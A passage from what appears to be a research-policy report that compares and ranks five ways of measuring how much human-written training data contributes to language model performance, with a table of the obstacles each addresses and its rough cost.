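Ablations are more informative than token counts, but the developer chooses which ones to publish. A company that authors are suing has a reason to report small effects for books, while one that promotes its proprietary data has a reason to report large effects for that data. An outside auditor with access to all the logs could check for selective reporting without publishing the corpus.

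### Information for the money

The next table shows which of the five measurements remove each of the four main obstacles: data and compute rising together, data quality that nobody can observe, developers' secrecy, and effects that change with scale.

| Measurement | Rising together | Hidden quality | Secrecy | Scale | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures with ablations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little new compute |
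| Three-factor experiment | Yes | Yes, for public corpora | No | Partly | $1 million |
| One recipe on each year's text | Yes | Partly | No | No | $160,000 |
| Withdrawn sources | Yes, within one model | Partly | Partly | Yes | Researchers' time and model queries |
| Attribution | No | Partly | No | No | One to two times ordinary training |

Disclosures come first because developers have already paid for most of the experiments, and no outsider can afford to repeat them at that scale. But disclosures are also the least likely to happen voluntarily.

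The three-factor experiment is the best use of outside money. Without the runs at 10^22 FLOP, it costs about a quarter as much, roughly $270,000, and would still show whether human origin matters and whether its effect depends on the recipe. The 10^22 FLOP runs are worth adding if the multipliers differ between the two smaller compute budgets, because the answer for larger models would then depend on the trend with scale.

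Training one recipe on each year's text ranks third. It costs less than even the reduced crossed experiment, but it can only show that the text improved, not whether the improvement came from the people who wrote it or the programs that selected it. Studying withdrawn sources ranks fourth because there are few withdrawals and they mostly reveal what models remember about particular works, though they are almost the only way for outsiders to study commercial models at full size. Attribution ranks last for this question, but it is much more useful for deciding which sources to remove in a real retraining experiment.
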